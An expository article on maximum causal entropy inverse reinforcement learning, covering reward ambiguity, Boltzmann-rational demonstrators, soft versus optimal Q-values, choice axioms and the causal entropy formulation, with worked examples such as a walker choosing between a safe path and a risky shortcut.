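# Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning and its point estimates of reward

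## Inferring a reward from observed behaviour

Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MCE IRL) is a machine-learning method that uses a record of what a person or agent, called the demonstrator, did to estimate what they want. It produces a reward function, which assigns each state of the world and each action a number measuring how much the demonstrator wants it. The method assumes that the demonstrator takes better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. A program starts with some reward function, computes how such a demonstrator would behave under it, and adjusts the function until the computed behaviour fits the record.

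Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, and MCE IRL is one of several methods for doing this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer supplies the reward and a program searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. That works when somebody can write the reward down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as an example of a task where this is hard. A driver trades speed against distance from other cars, pedestrians and the kerb, and Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could state the right weight for each, although both were competent drivers.

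Copying the driver's actions would avoid the difficulty, but copied actions can stop working when the surroundings change. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even a slight change in an environment's noise can make learned behaviour unusable, while the reward behind it still applies. Social scientists often want the reward for its own sake. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, mentions labour economists who study which job offers workers accept, and health economists who want to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit.

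### The Markov decision process

IRL researchers usually describe the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP includes a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for choosing the starting state, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. The horizon $T$ is the number of steps, possibly infinite, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The last component is the reward $r(s, a)$, which is missing from the MDP that IRL starts with.

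Real inverse reinforcement learning problems can be large. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled the road network around Pittsburgh as an MDP with more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 moves at intersections as actions. The demonstrations were GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles.

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. An agent following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states it visits and actions it takes. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with a reward received after $t$ steps multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

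The optimal Q of an action, written $Q^*(s, a)$, is the expected return from taking that action now and choosing perfectly ever after:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

With a finite horizon, a program can solve this equation backwards from the last step, where the optimal Q is the immediate reward. At each earlier step, the optimal Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted average, over the possible next states, of the highest Q among the actions available in each state. This procedure is value iteration, and MCE IRL uses a modified form of it.

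If each of 300,000 road segments had its own reward, there would be far too many rewards to estimate. Researchers therefore often assume a reward that is linear in features, $r(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is a list of measurable properties, $\theta$ is a list of weights, and the dot means that matching items are multiplied and the results added up. To learn what taxi drivers want, Ziebart and his co-authors estimated 22 weights, one for each feature, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns.

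### The shortcut example

In a simple example, a walker makes a single choice between two actions. The action "safe" always reaches the goal, which has reward 1. The action "shortcut" reaches either the goal or a ditch, each with probability 1/2. The ditch has reward $-w$, where $w$ is unknown to an observer. There is no discounting. The observer watches ten such choices and sees nine safe and one shortcut.

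The example adapts "RiskyPath" from *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022), which simplified it from Brian Ziebart's doctoral thesis. In the primer's version, the safe route takes two steps and the bad outcome has a known reward of −100. Here, the safe route is a single action, and we infer how bad the ditch is.

The optimal Q of "safe" is 1. The optimal Q of "shortcut" is the average of 1 and $-w$, or $(1-w)/2$. If $w$ is 3, the optimal Q of "shortcut" is −1, two units less than that of "safe". The inverse temperature, beta, measures how reliably the walker picks the better action. It ranges from 0 for random choice to infinity for perfect choice, and equals 1 in the example.

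### Too many rewards fit

In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) posed the IRL problem as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its environment. As stated, the problem is ill-posed, meaning that it lacks a unique answer. For example, if every state and action has reward zero, then every policy earns zero and is therefore optimal. The zero reward is consistent with any behaviour, so it gives an observer no information about the demonstrator.

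Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) restates their condition for a finite MDP whose rewards depend on the state alone. Label the observed action in every state $a_1$. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0,$$

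where $R$ lists the rewards of the states, $P_{a_1}$ and $P_a$ are tables of transition probabilities, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the last sign means "at least zero in every entry". The inverse matrix turns rewards into the values of states under the observed policy. So the condition requires the observed action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any alternative leads to. Setting $R$ to zero satisfies it trivially. And if some $R$ satisfies it, so does $R$ times any positive number.

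Ng and Russell chose among the remaining rewards by favouring those under which the observed action is much better than the next best, and those that are zero in most states. These preferences are sensible, but the demonstrations do not support them over others.

Excluding implausible rewards can still leave more than one that explains the observed behaviour. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) give a four-state example in which the observed action in one state leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each. A high reward in any of these three states could reasonably explain the behaviour. Longer records do not resolve the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell with the observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

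The walker example shows how poorly the assumption of perfect choice serves an observer. Had all ten choices been safe, every $w$ from −1 upwards would fit equally well, from a ditch as pleasant as the goal to a fatal one. A perfect chooser takes both actions only when they are equal in value, which requires $w = -1$, so the single shortcut would force the observer to conclude that the walker likes the ditch as much as the goal. A model that allows for mistakes avoids this, and the frequency of each choice then carries information about $w$. A zero reward also no longer explains every behaviour, since *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that constant rewards predict uniformly random choice in the maximum entropy framework. Other ambiguities remain, but fixing the goal's reward at 1 hides most of them in the example.

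### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng found a way to do without the true reward, provided that the aim is only to perform as well as the demonstrator. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of each feature along a trajectory:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

If the reward is linear in the features with weight vector $\theta$, the expected return of a policy $\pi$ is $\theta \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the vector of the policy's feature expectations. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have equal expected returns for every $\theta$. If their feature expectations are within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other and $\theta$ has length at most 1, their expected returns differ by at most $\epsilon$.

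Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It looks for the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes an optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin falls below $\epsilon$. A suitable random mixture of the collected policies then comes within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's feature expectations. The number of demonstrations that suffices for their guarantee is

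$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta},$$

where $k$ is the number of features and $\delta$ the tolerated chance of failure. The number of states does not appear in it, which is a large part of the method's appeal. The guarantee does lean on the choice of features. If the true reward also depends on something outside the list, performance can fall short by an amount proportional to the largest error in the linear approximation.

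Abbeel and Ng stated that the reward weights their algorithm finds need not be the demonstrator's. Matching the demonstrator's average features does not determine the policy either. Suppose a commuter has three routes to work, of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, minutes are the only feature, and the commuter's trips average 20 minutes. Always taking the middle route matches that average, as does choosing with equal probability between the shortest and longest routes or among all three. In other cases, many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a commuter who always takes the 10-minute route is optimal under any negative weight on minutes.

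This matters little for reproducing the commute, but it matters when the roads change. A policy that matches the observed commute is not guaranteed to match the driver's behaviour on a new map, and predicting the new route requires knowing the reward's weight on travel time.

### Entropy, likelihood and posterior

Ziebart and his colleagues used entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random outcome is, to choose among the matching policies. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where the logarithm is natural. A fair coin has entropy 0.69, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has entropy 0.33, and a two-headed coin has entropy 0. For the commuter, always taking the middle route has entropy 0, tossing a coin between the two extremes has entropy 0.69, and picking at random among all three routes has entropy 1.10.

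Under the principle of maximum entropy, the analyst chooses the most random distribution that agrees with the data, because any other would add preferences that the data don't support. In the commuter example, this is the last policy. The causal entropy in MCE IRL measures the randomness of each action given only what has happened up to that moment. This restriction matters when chance affects the outcome, as it does on the way past the ditch.

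Suppose a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten tosses. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data. For this particular sequence, the likelihood is 0.039 if the coin's chance of heads is 0.9, and 0.001 if it is 0.5. Maximum likelihood means choosing the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, which here is a 0.9 chance of heads. A prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses before anyone sees the data. Multiplying it by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution afterwards. If every chance of heads was equally probable beforehand, the posterior probability that the true chance is below 0.7 is 11 per cent. The maximum-likelihood answer, 0.9, is a point estimate, a single value that does not show this uncertainty.

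### Two answers to the same ambiguity

IRL researchers have inferred both distributions over rewards and single estimates. Ramachandran and Amir argued in 2007 that a typical IRL problem contains too little information to determine a single answer, and computed a posterior over rewards, an approach now called Bayesian IRL. A year later, the Pittsburgh taxi study used maximum entropy to obtain a single stochastic policy and a single set of weights. Ziebart's 2010 work supplied the causal version, which correctly handles stochastic environments. Economists had separately developed much the same model. In dynamic discrete choice models, which go back to John Rust's work in 1987, a person always picks the best option, but each option's appeal includes a random component that the analyst cannot see. Kang proves that, with suitably scaled random components, this model and the entropy-based one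 predict identical behaviour.

The case for estimating a single reward rather than a posterior over rewards has been largely practical. Gleave and Toyer observed in 2022 that Bayesian IRL had worked only in relatively simple settings, such as small MDPs with discrete states, whereas researchers had extended maximum entropy methods to learning from pixels and to simulated robots. Both approaches start from the same kind of record of behaviour, but a point estimate discards some of the information that a posterior would keep.

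For the walker, a point estimate is a single value of $w$. With beta at 1, nine safe choices and one shortcut are most probable when $w$ is about 3.4, but they are more than three quarters as probable when $w$ is 2 or 5. The differences between these values are harmless at the same fork, because the safe path is better for any $w$ above −1. At a new fork, where the ditch is a remote risk and the shortcut saves an hour, a machine choosing for the walker could make the right or wrong choice depending on which value it used.

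## The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator

The estimate of 3.4 for the ditch depends on a rule that turns values into choice frequencies. MCE IRL shares this rule with most Bayesian IRL. In state $s$, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q(s,a'))},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ in $s$, and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. Machine-learning researchers call this function the softmax. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it cancels from the ratio of any two of them:

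$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \exp\big(\beta\,[Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)]\big).$$

The demonstrator's choice probabilities depend only on differences in value between actions. Adding 100 to the value of every action leaves them unchanged. Each extra unit of difference between two actions multiplies the odds of choosing the higher-valued one by $e^\beta$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$.

### What beta controls

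In the shortcut example, "safe" is better than "shortcut" by $(1+w)/2$. If $w$ is 3, a walker with a beta of 1 takes the safe path 88 per cent of the time. An observer who sees nine safe choices for every shortcut works backwards and estimates the difference as $\ln 9$, about 2.2, which makes $w$ about 3.4.

The table gives the probability of taking the worse of two actions.

| Cost of the mistake | Beta 0 | Beta 1 | Beta 5 | Beta infinite |
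|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 48% | 38% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 27% | 0.7% | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.7% | almost 0 | 0 |

At beta 1, a mistake that loses 5 units of reward is about 70 times rarer than one that loses 0.1, so an observer can measure how bad the ditch is. If the walker instead took the better path most of the time and otherwise picked at random, a rule called epsilon-greedy in reinforcement learning, it would make as many mistakes at a cliff as at a puddle. The observer could then infer only that $w$ is above −1.

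Because the exponential is never zero, every action has a positive probability at any finite beta, and no record of behaviour is impossible under the model. Beta has meaning only relative to the units of reward, since doubling every reward and halving beta leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For this reason, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) sets the temperature to 1.

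### Two models with one name

The formula does not specify how the demonstrator values what comes after the present action. One option is to use the optimal Q, which means that the demonstrator may choose a suboptimal action now but evaluates each action as if all later ones will be optimal. Ramachandran and Amir built Bayesian IRL on this assumption, and it remains standard there. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) compute the likelihood of the observed actions by multiplying their softmax probabilities, with the optimal Q in the exponent.

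MCE IRL uses the soft Q, which values later choices differently:

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\text{soft}}(s'), \qquad V^{\text{soft}}(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a}\exp(\beta Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)).$$

The optimal Q has a maximum over actions where the soft Q has the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. This "soft maximum" is at least as large as the true maximum and exceeds it by at most $\ln k / \beta$ when there are $k$ actions. It equals the average soft Q of the demonstrator's actions plus their entropy divided by $\beta$, which is why Gleave and Toyer describe the demonstrator as maximising return plus a bonus for randomising. The next section derives this form from maximum entropy. An entropy bonus can also produce the optimal-Q policy, but *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) links that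 policy to a bonus that applies one time step at a time, so the randomness of later choices adds nothing to the value of present ones.

The term "Boltzmann-rational" is used inconsistently. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reserve it for the optimal-Q model, while Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, applies it to a softmax over the soft Q. The two models agree at the walker's fork, because no further choice follows and both Q-values equal the expected reward.

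### The corridor and the room

A person stands in front of two doors. One leads to a corridor with a single exit, and the other to a room with $n$ exits. Every exit has reward 1, walking has reward 0, there is no discounting, and beta is 1.

The optimal Q of both doors is 1, so an optimal-Q demonstrator picks each half the time. The soft Q of the corridor is also 1, since the logarithm of a single exponential gives back the original number. The soft Q of the room is

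$$\log(n\,e^{1}) = 1 + \ln n,$$

so a soft-Q demonstrator chooses the room over the corridor by $n$ to 1. With ten exits, that is 91 per cent of the time.

If each exit of the room is worse than the corridor's exit by an amount $d$, the odds in favour of the room become $n\,e^{-d}$ to 1. The soft-Q demonstrator still enters the room more often than not as long as $d$ is less than $\ln n$, which is 2.3 for ten exits. With ten exits and $d = 2$, the soft-Q demonstrator picks the room 58 per cent of the time, while an optimal-Q demonstrator picks it 12 per cent of the time. At other values of beta the limit is $\ln n/\beta$, so having more exits offsets a smaller loss as beta grows.

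Skalse and Abate treat the two models as distinct for this reason. They define a class of behaviours in which every action has nonzero probability and the most probable action in each state is optimal. Softmax policies over the optimal Q belong to this class at every beta, but MCE policies do not, because they may favour suboptimal actions. If a person chose the corridor and the ten-exit room equally often, an observer using the optimal Q would infer that all the exits are equally good, while one using the soft Q would infer that each exit in the room is worse by 2.3.

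Ziebart and colleagues used the two-exit version of this example to argue against the optimal-Q model. Three equally good roads lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The optimal-Q model gives the separate road a probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, with a different distribution for the journey back. Their own model gives each road a probability of one third. They also objected that, under the optimal-Q model, the policy with the highest reward may not be the most probable.

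They then compared the models on held-out trips by the Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On a road network, where moves are deterministic, their path-based model is equivalent to the soft-Q model. Its most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3 per cent for the optimal-Q model. It matched at least nine tenths of the route on 53.0 per cent of trips, compared with 50.4 per cent for the optimal-Q model. These differences were statistically significant, but they are small and so only weak evidence about which model is right.

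In many environments the choice of model makes little difference. *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021) compares both policies on an open grid, where each step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal. Their values differ greatly, and the entropy bonus is so large that the soft cost of reaching the goal is negative from every cell. Yet the differences in value between moves are similar under both policies, and both lead to the goal. Every cell has the same four moves, so most of the bonus cancels when moves are compared. The bonus matters more where one route has many more choices than another.

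### Why the exponential?

The oldest argument for the softmax comes from the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Luce assumed that every available option has some chance of being chosen, and that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on the other options. If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee, adding juice to the menu may make both less likely but must leave the ratio at two to one. Economists call this second assumption independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) explains that the two assumptions imply that each option has a weight, and that a person picks it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight.

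Weights alone do not give the exponential. For that, the ratio must also depend only on the difference in value between the two options. Call the ratio for a difference $d$ $\psi(d)$. If $a$ is better than $b$ by $d_1$, and $b$ is better than $c$ by $d_2$, then multiplying the ratio of $a$ to $b$ by that of $b$ to $c$ must give the ratio of $a$ to $c$:

$$\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2).$$

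If a difference of 1 produces odds of three to one, a difference of 2 must produce odds of nine to one. The only increasing functions of the difference $d$ with this property are $\exp(\beta d)$ with $\beta > 0$.

The argument needs at least three options. Pitis points out that with two, any increasing function of the difference satisfies independence. The walker has only two paths, so the axiom does not determine what $w$ to infer when the walker takes the safe path nine times in ten. If the walker's noise were normally distributed, with the same spread as the noise that produces the softmax, the estimate of $w$ would be 3.6 instead of 3.4. But if the walker took the safe path 999 times in 1,000, the estimate would be 12.8 with the softmax and 10.2 with the normal distribution. The choice of model matters most when mistakes are rare, and demonstrations then contain few examples of them.

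Daniel McFadden's random utility model reaches the softmax from another direction. As in the economists' dynamic discrete choice models, the person takes the option with the highest total of a value $Q_i$ and a random term hidden from the observer. Suppose the random terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. The probability that every total is below $x$ is then

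$$\prod_i \exp\big(-e^{Q_i - x}\big) = \exp\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_i e^{Q_i}\Big).$$

The right-hand side is the formula for a single Gumbel variable shifted by $\log \sum_i e^{Q_i}$, so the best of several options behaves like one option whose value is their soft maximum. The softmax gives the probability that an option beats the best of the rest, and a larger beta means the random terms are less spread out.

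Pitis cites a 1977 result by John Yellott that if the random terms are independent and identically distributed, and there are at least three options, independence of irrelevant alternatives holds exactly when the noise is Gumbel. Within that class of models, McFadden's argument and Luce's therefore rest on equivalent assumptions. Pitis mentions one possible independent reason to assume Gumbel noise, since repeatedly taking the maximum of noisy estimates can produce approximately Gumbel errors. Nobody has yet made that argument exact for sequences of choices.

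### Why later options count

Luce's axiom and McFadden's model describe a single choice, so they don't determine whether to use the optimal Q or the soft Q. In 1987 John Rust extended random utility to sequences of choices in a study of when Harold Zurcher replaced bus engines. In these models, the person receives new random terms in every period and knows their distribution but not their future values. If the random terms have mean zero, the expected value of a future choice is the soft maximum of its options, and the person's values satisfy the soft Q equations.

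On this account the room really is better than the corridor. A person in the room sees ten random terms and takes the exit with the best total, which is on average $\ln 10$ higher than that of a single exit. Fudenberg and Strzalecki observe that each added option gives another chance of a good draw and has no downside.

If the randomness comes from error or inattention, that reasoning fails, because a person might take a bad exit by accident. Fudenberg and Strzalecki therefore subtract a penalty from the value of a set of options, equal to a "choice aversion" parameter times the logarithm of the number of options. When the parameter is 0, the result is the soft Q. When it is 1, the person wants to remove options that are worse than average. The table shows what different places are worth to someone about to enter them, for beta 1 and no discounting.

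| Exits | Optimal Q | Soft Q | With choice aversion of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exit worth 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten exits worth 1 | 1 | 3.30 | 1 |
| One exit worth 1, one worth −3 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.33 |

A person who is already inside and choosing an exit behaves identically in all three columns, because subtracting the same number from every option leaves the softmax unchanged. Only choices between places can distinguish the columns. Fudenberg and Strzalecki show that the soft-Q person likes to decide early, while someone with a choice aversion of 1 or more prefers to postpone decisions. They argue that models should allow for choice aversion to the extent that people postpone decisions.

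Skalse and Abate offer a psychological reason for the soft Q. A traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes, because missing a connection would have serious consequences. The soft Q captures some of this caution. Suppose that two rooms each have one exit worth 1. A room whose other exit is worth 0.9 has a soft value of 1.64, while one whose other exit is worth −3 has a soft value of only 1.02. But a corridor with only the good exit has a soft value of 1, lower than either room, even though a person afraid of mistakes would prefer the corridor.

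Pitis tries to derive the whole soft-Q model from axioms. Expected-utility theory makes this difficult because it values a lottery at the average of its outcomes. Picking at random among ten exits worth 1 each is then worth exactly 1, so the extra $\ln 10$ in the soft value looks like an error. Pitis therefore applies the averaging rule only to what the environment does, such as whether the shortcut ends in the ditch, and uses different rules for what the agent selects.

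Pitis assumes that preferences between lotteries over fixed plans obey expected-utility theory and stay consistent over time. These conditions give the usual relation between the value of an action and the value of the states that follow, and Pitis assumes that the relation still holds when those states offer a choice. Pitis also assumes that the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on their difference in value, as in the extended version of Luce's argument, and that the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed. The last assumptions are that better actions are more probable and that improving an action never makes the whole set worth less. Given at least three actions and discounting, Pitis proves that an agent satisfies the premises about choice if and only if it follows a softmax over the soft Q for some positive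 beta.

The premise about lost value produces the bonus for options. Together with the other premises, it implies that removing an action of probability $p$ lowers the agent's value by $-\ln(1-p)/\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, closing one of ten equal exits lowers the value by 0.11, and closing one of the last two lowers it by 0.69. Closing nine of the ten one after another lowers it by $\ln 10$ in total, which equals the room's advantage over the corridor. The optimal-Q model violates this premise. In that model, a demonstrator might take one inferior action 20 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time, yet removing either leaves the value unchanged while a better action remains.

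Pitis acknowledges that the premise is strong and that the argument assumes the value of choice instead of explaining it. The axioms are also meant as principles for designing agents, whereas Luce wanted to describe people. A designer can decide that an agent should value its options, but an observer inferring a human's reward has to establish empirically whether that person would give up two units of reward for ten exits. For a human demonstrator, the random utility account is the more relevant defence of the soft Q, though it is only as sound as its assumptions about noise.

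### Duplicated actions

Independence of irrelevant alternatives has a counterexample that goes back to the economist Gerard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book and is now usually told with buses. A commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and does each half the time. The company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Independence requires the car and the red bus to remain equally likely, and the blue bus must match the red one, so each gets a third. The predicted probability of driving therefore falls from a half to a third, even though the new bus differs from the old one only in colour. A more sensible prediction is 50 per cent for the car and 25 per cent for each bus.

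Ziebart and his colleagues objected to these same percentages in their three-road example. Whether the percentages are right depends on how different the two joined roads are. If the two split at the start and cross different districts, a third for each of the three roads is reasonable. If they differ only in the last few metres, they are nearly the same option, like the red bus and the blue bus, and the optimal-Q model's percentages are reasonable.

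In IRL, the analyst decides which actions count as separate alternatives, and this choice can change the reward estimate even when the observed behavior is the same. Suppose the walker can pass the ditch on the left or the right, with the same risk either way, and the analyst lists these as two actions. Each then accounts for half of the single observed shortcut, so the odds of "safe" against either one are 18 to 1, and the estimate of $w$ rises from 3.4 to 4.8. If the analyst instead splits the safe path into its left and right pavements, the estimate falls to 2.0.

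Pitis gives an example with a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The softmax gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91 per cent and the one different response 9 per cent. The nested logit, which McFadden introduced in 1978, reduces this distortion by sorting actions into groups, or nests, though the analyst has to decide which actions belong together. It uses one inverse temperature, $\mu$, for the choice between nests and another, $\beta_k$, for the choice within nest $k$. A nest of $n$ equally good actions counts as $n^{\mu/\beta_k}$ alternatives. If the two parameters are equal, this is the ordinary softmax. If $\mu$ is half of $\beta_k$, the ten paraphrases count as 3.2 responses and get a combined probability of 76 per cent, which falls towards 50 per cent as the ratio $\mu/\beta_k$ approaches zero.

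Duplicate actions are a bigger problem under the soft Q because they also affect earlier decisions. If the ten exits are adjacent doors onto the same pavement, an optimal-Q demonstrator remains indifferent between the room and the corridor, while a soft-Q demonstrator still favours the room by ten to one. Continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, raise a similar problem. They can't be counted individually, so the analyst must choose a measure that sets the weight of each range of angles. Pitis notes that this choice is an additional input to the model.

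### Errors at different moments

The models also assume that the randomness in one choice is unrelated to the randomness in the next. Bajgar and colleagues explicitly assume the demonstrator's actions are independent given the optimal Q values, which lets them multiply the probabilities. Fudenberg and Strzalecki likewise assume that a choice from a given menu does not depend on past choices, though they believe their approach could accommodate history by including it in the state.

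Decisions may not be independent if something the observer cannot see persists between them. For example, a walker with a sore knee may take the shortcut every day for a week. Independence can also fail because choosing changes the person, as when one dry crossing starts a habit. In both cases ten observations contain less information than ten independent decisions would. Recording the same decision repeatedly has a similar effect. If an analyst enters each of the ten observations five times, the likelihood of $w = 2$ relative to the best estimate drops from 77 to 27 per cent. The best estimate stays at 3.4, but a posterior becomes much narrower than the evidence warrants. A sore knee that lasts for the whole record is worse because it shifts the estimate, and further observations make the observer more confident in the wrong number.

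The soft Q assumes fresh randomness at every step, so its values also depend on how finely the analyst divides time. Suppose an open square takes ten paces to cross, with two equally good directions at each pace. At beta 1 and without discounting, the soft Q adds $\ln 2$ for every pace, or 6.9 in all. If the analyst records the crossing as one move with two possible directions, it adds 0.69. A real pedestrian who has decided to keep left does not reconsider at every pace, and gains nothing when the analyst uses shorter time steps. But an observer who fits the ten-pace version to someone who chooses the square and a narrow alley equally often would conclude that this person dislikes the square by 6.9 units.

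## Causal entropy and soft value iteration

The soft Q also follows from an argument about prediction that makes no assumption about the noise in people's choices. Suppose an observer knows a demonstrator's feature expectations and nothing else about how they act. The most random policy that reproduces those expectations is a softmax over the soft Q, if the observer measures randomness by causal entropy.

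Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, took their measure from information theory, where researchers had used it to analyse communication channels with feedback. It starts from the causally conditioned probability of a sequence of actions $A$ given a sequence of states $S$:

$$P(A \,\|\, S) = \prod_{t} P(A_t \mid S_{0:t}, A_{0:t-1}).$$

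Each factor conditions on the states up to time $t$ and the actions before it, which is all the demonstrator could have known. Causal entropy is the expected value of $-\log P(A \,\|\, S)$. For a policy that looks only at the present state, it is

$$H(A \,\|\, S) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi_t(A_t \mid S_t)\Big].$$

If rewards are discounted, Gleave and Toyer also multiply the entropy term for step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so that reward and entropy shrink at the same rate.

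Ordinary conditional entropy puts the whole state sequence $S_{0:T-1}$ in every factor, including states that come after the action. Later states often give the action away: a walker lying in the ditch must have taken the shortcut. The entropy of whole trajectories has a different fault, because it adds the randomness of the environment to that of the actions:

$$H(S, A) = H(A \,\|\, S) + \sum_t H(S_t \mid S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}).$$

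At the walker's fork, an observer with no data would guess differently depending on which of the three measures they use. Here the outcome (goal or ditch) counts as part of the state sequence.

| Measure | Value if the walker chooses evenly | Chance of "safe" that maximises it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal entropy | 0.69 | 50% |
| Conditional entropy | 0.48 | 45% |
| Whole-trajectory entropy | 1.04 | 33% |

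If we know nothing about the walker, it is sensible to guess that either route is equally likely. Maximising entropy over whole trajectories makes the shortcut twice as likely as the other route, only because the shortcut can end in two ways. Gleave and Toyer describe this as a bias towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

Under causal conditioning, the demonstrator's actions can depend on the past but not on the future. Heim (2019), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagines ships that reach a port through a single channel. Ships from the east turn north-east after the channel, and ships from the west turn north-west. A policy with memory can predict each turn, while one that depends only on the ship's position gives both turns a probability of one half. MCE IRL normally produces a memoryless policy, because remembering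 the past cannot raise the causal entropy when the transitions are Markov and the features add up step by step. If the policy is to depend on a ship's origin, the analyst has to include the origin in the state.

The definition also covers demonstrators who cannot see the whole state. Ziebart and his co-authors simulated a mechanic who tests and replaces parts of a car that won't start, and they conditioned each action on the test results so far, not on the hidden faults. Their model predicted the mechanic's next action better than one based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data. The simulated mechanic chose actions by adding normally distributed noise to the optimal Q, so the model predicted well even though its assumptions did not exactly match how the mechanic chose.

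### The constrained problem

The problem that Ziebart and colleagues posed is to find the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's feature expectations. With discounting, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\; H(A \,\|\, S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

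where $\mathcal{D}$ stands for the demonstrations and the probabilities in every state must add up to 1. The observer knows the transition probabilities. Beta is 1 from here on, since any other value only rescales the weights.

A driver comes to a junction where turning right ends the trip and turning left leads to a second junction. There, turning right also ends the trip, and turning left takes the driver past the market. The only feature is whether the trip passes the market, and one trip in four does. If $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities of turning left at the first and second junctions, a policy matches this frequency whenever $xy = 1/4$. A driver who turns left half the time at each junction matches it, as does one who always turns left at the first and turns left a quarter of the time at the second.

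There are three possible trips. The market trip must have probability 1/4, and entropy is highest when the other two have probability 3/8 each. The driver then turns left with probability 5/8 at the start and 2/5 at the second junction. The causal entropy of this policy is 1.08, compared with 1.04 for the coin-tosser and 0.56 for the driver who always starts with a left.

A small sample can produce a target that is misleading or that no policy can attain. Suppose the walker took the shortcut in one record out of ten and ended in the ditch. Matching that frequency of ditch visits requires taking the safe path 80 per cent of the time. If the shortcut had by chance led to the goal instead, the ditch would never appear in the records, and only a walker who always takes the safe path would fit. An observer who knows the odds can count the shortcut as half a visit to the ditch, which gives the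 correct 90 per cent for the safe path. Ziebart and his co-authors point out that computing both sides of the constraint with the same transition probabilities makes the target attainable.

### From multipliers to reward weights

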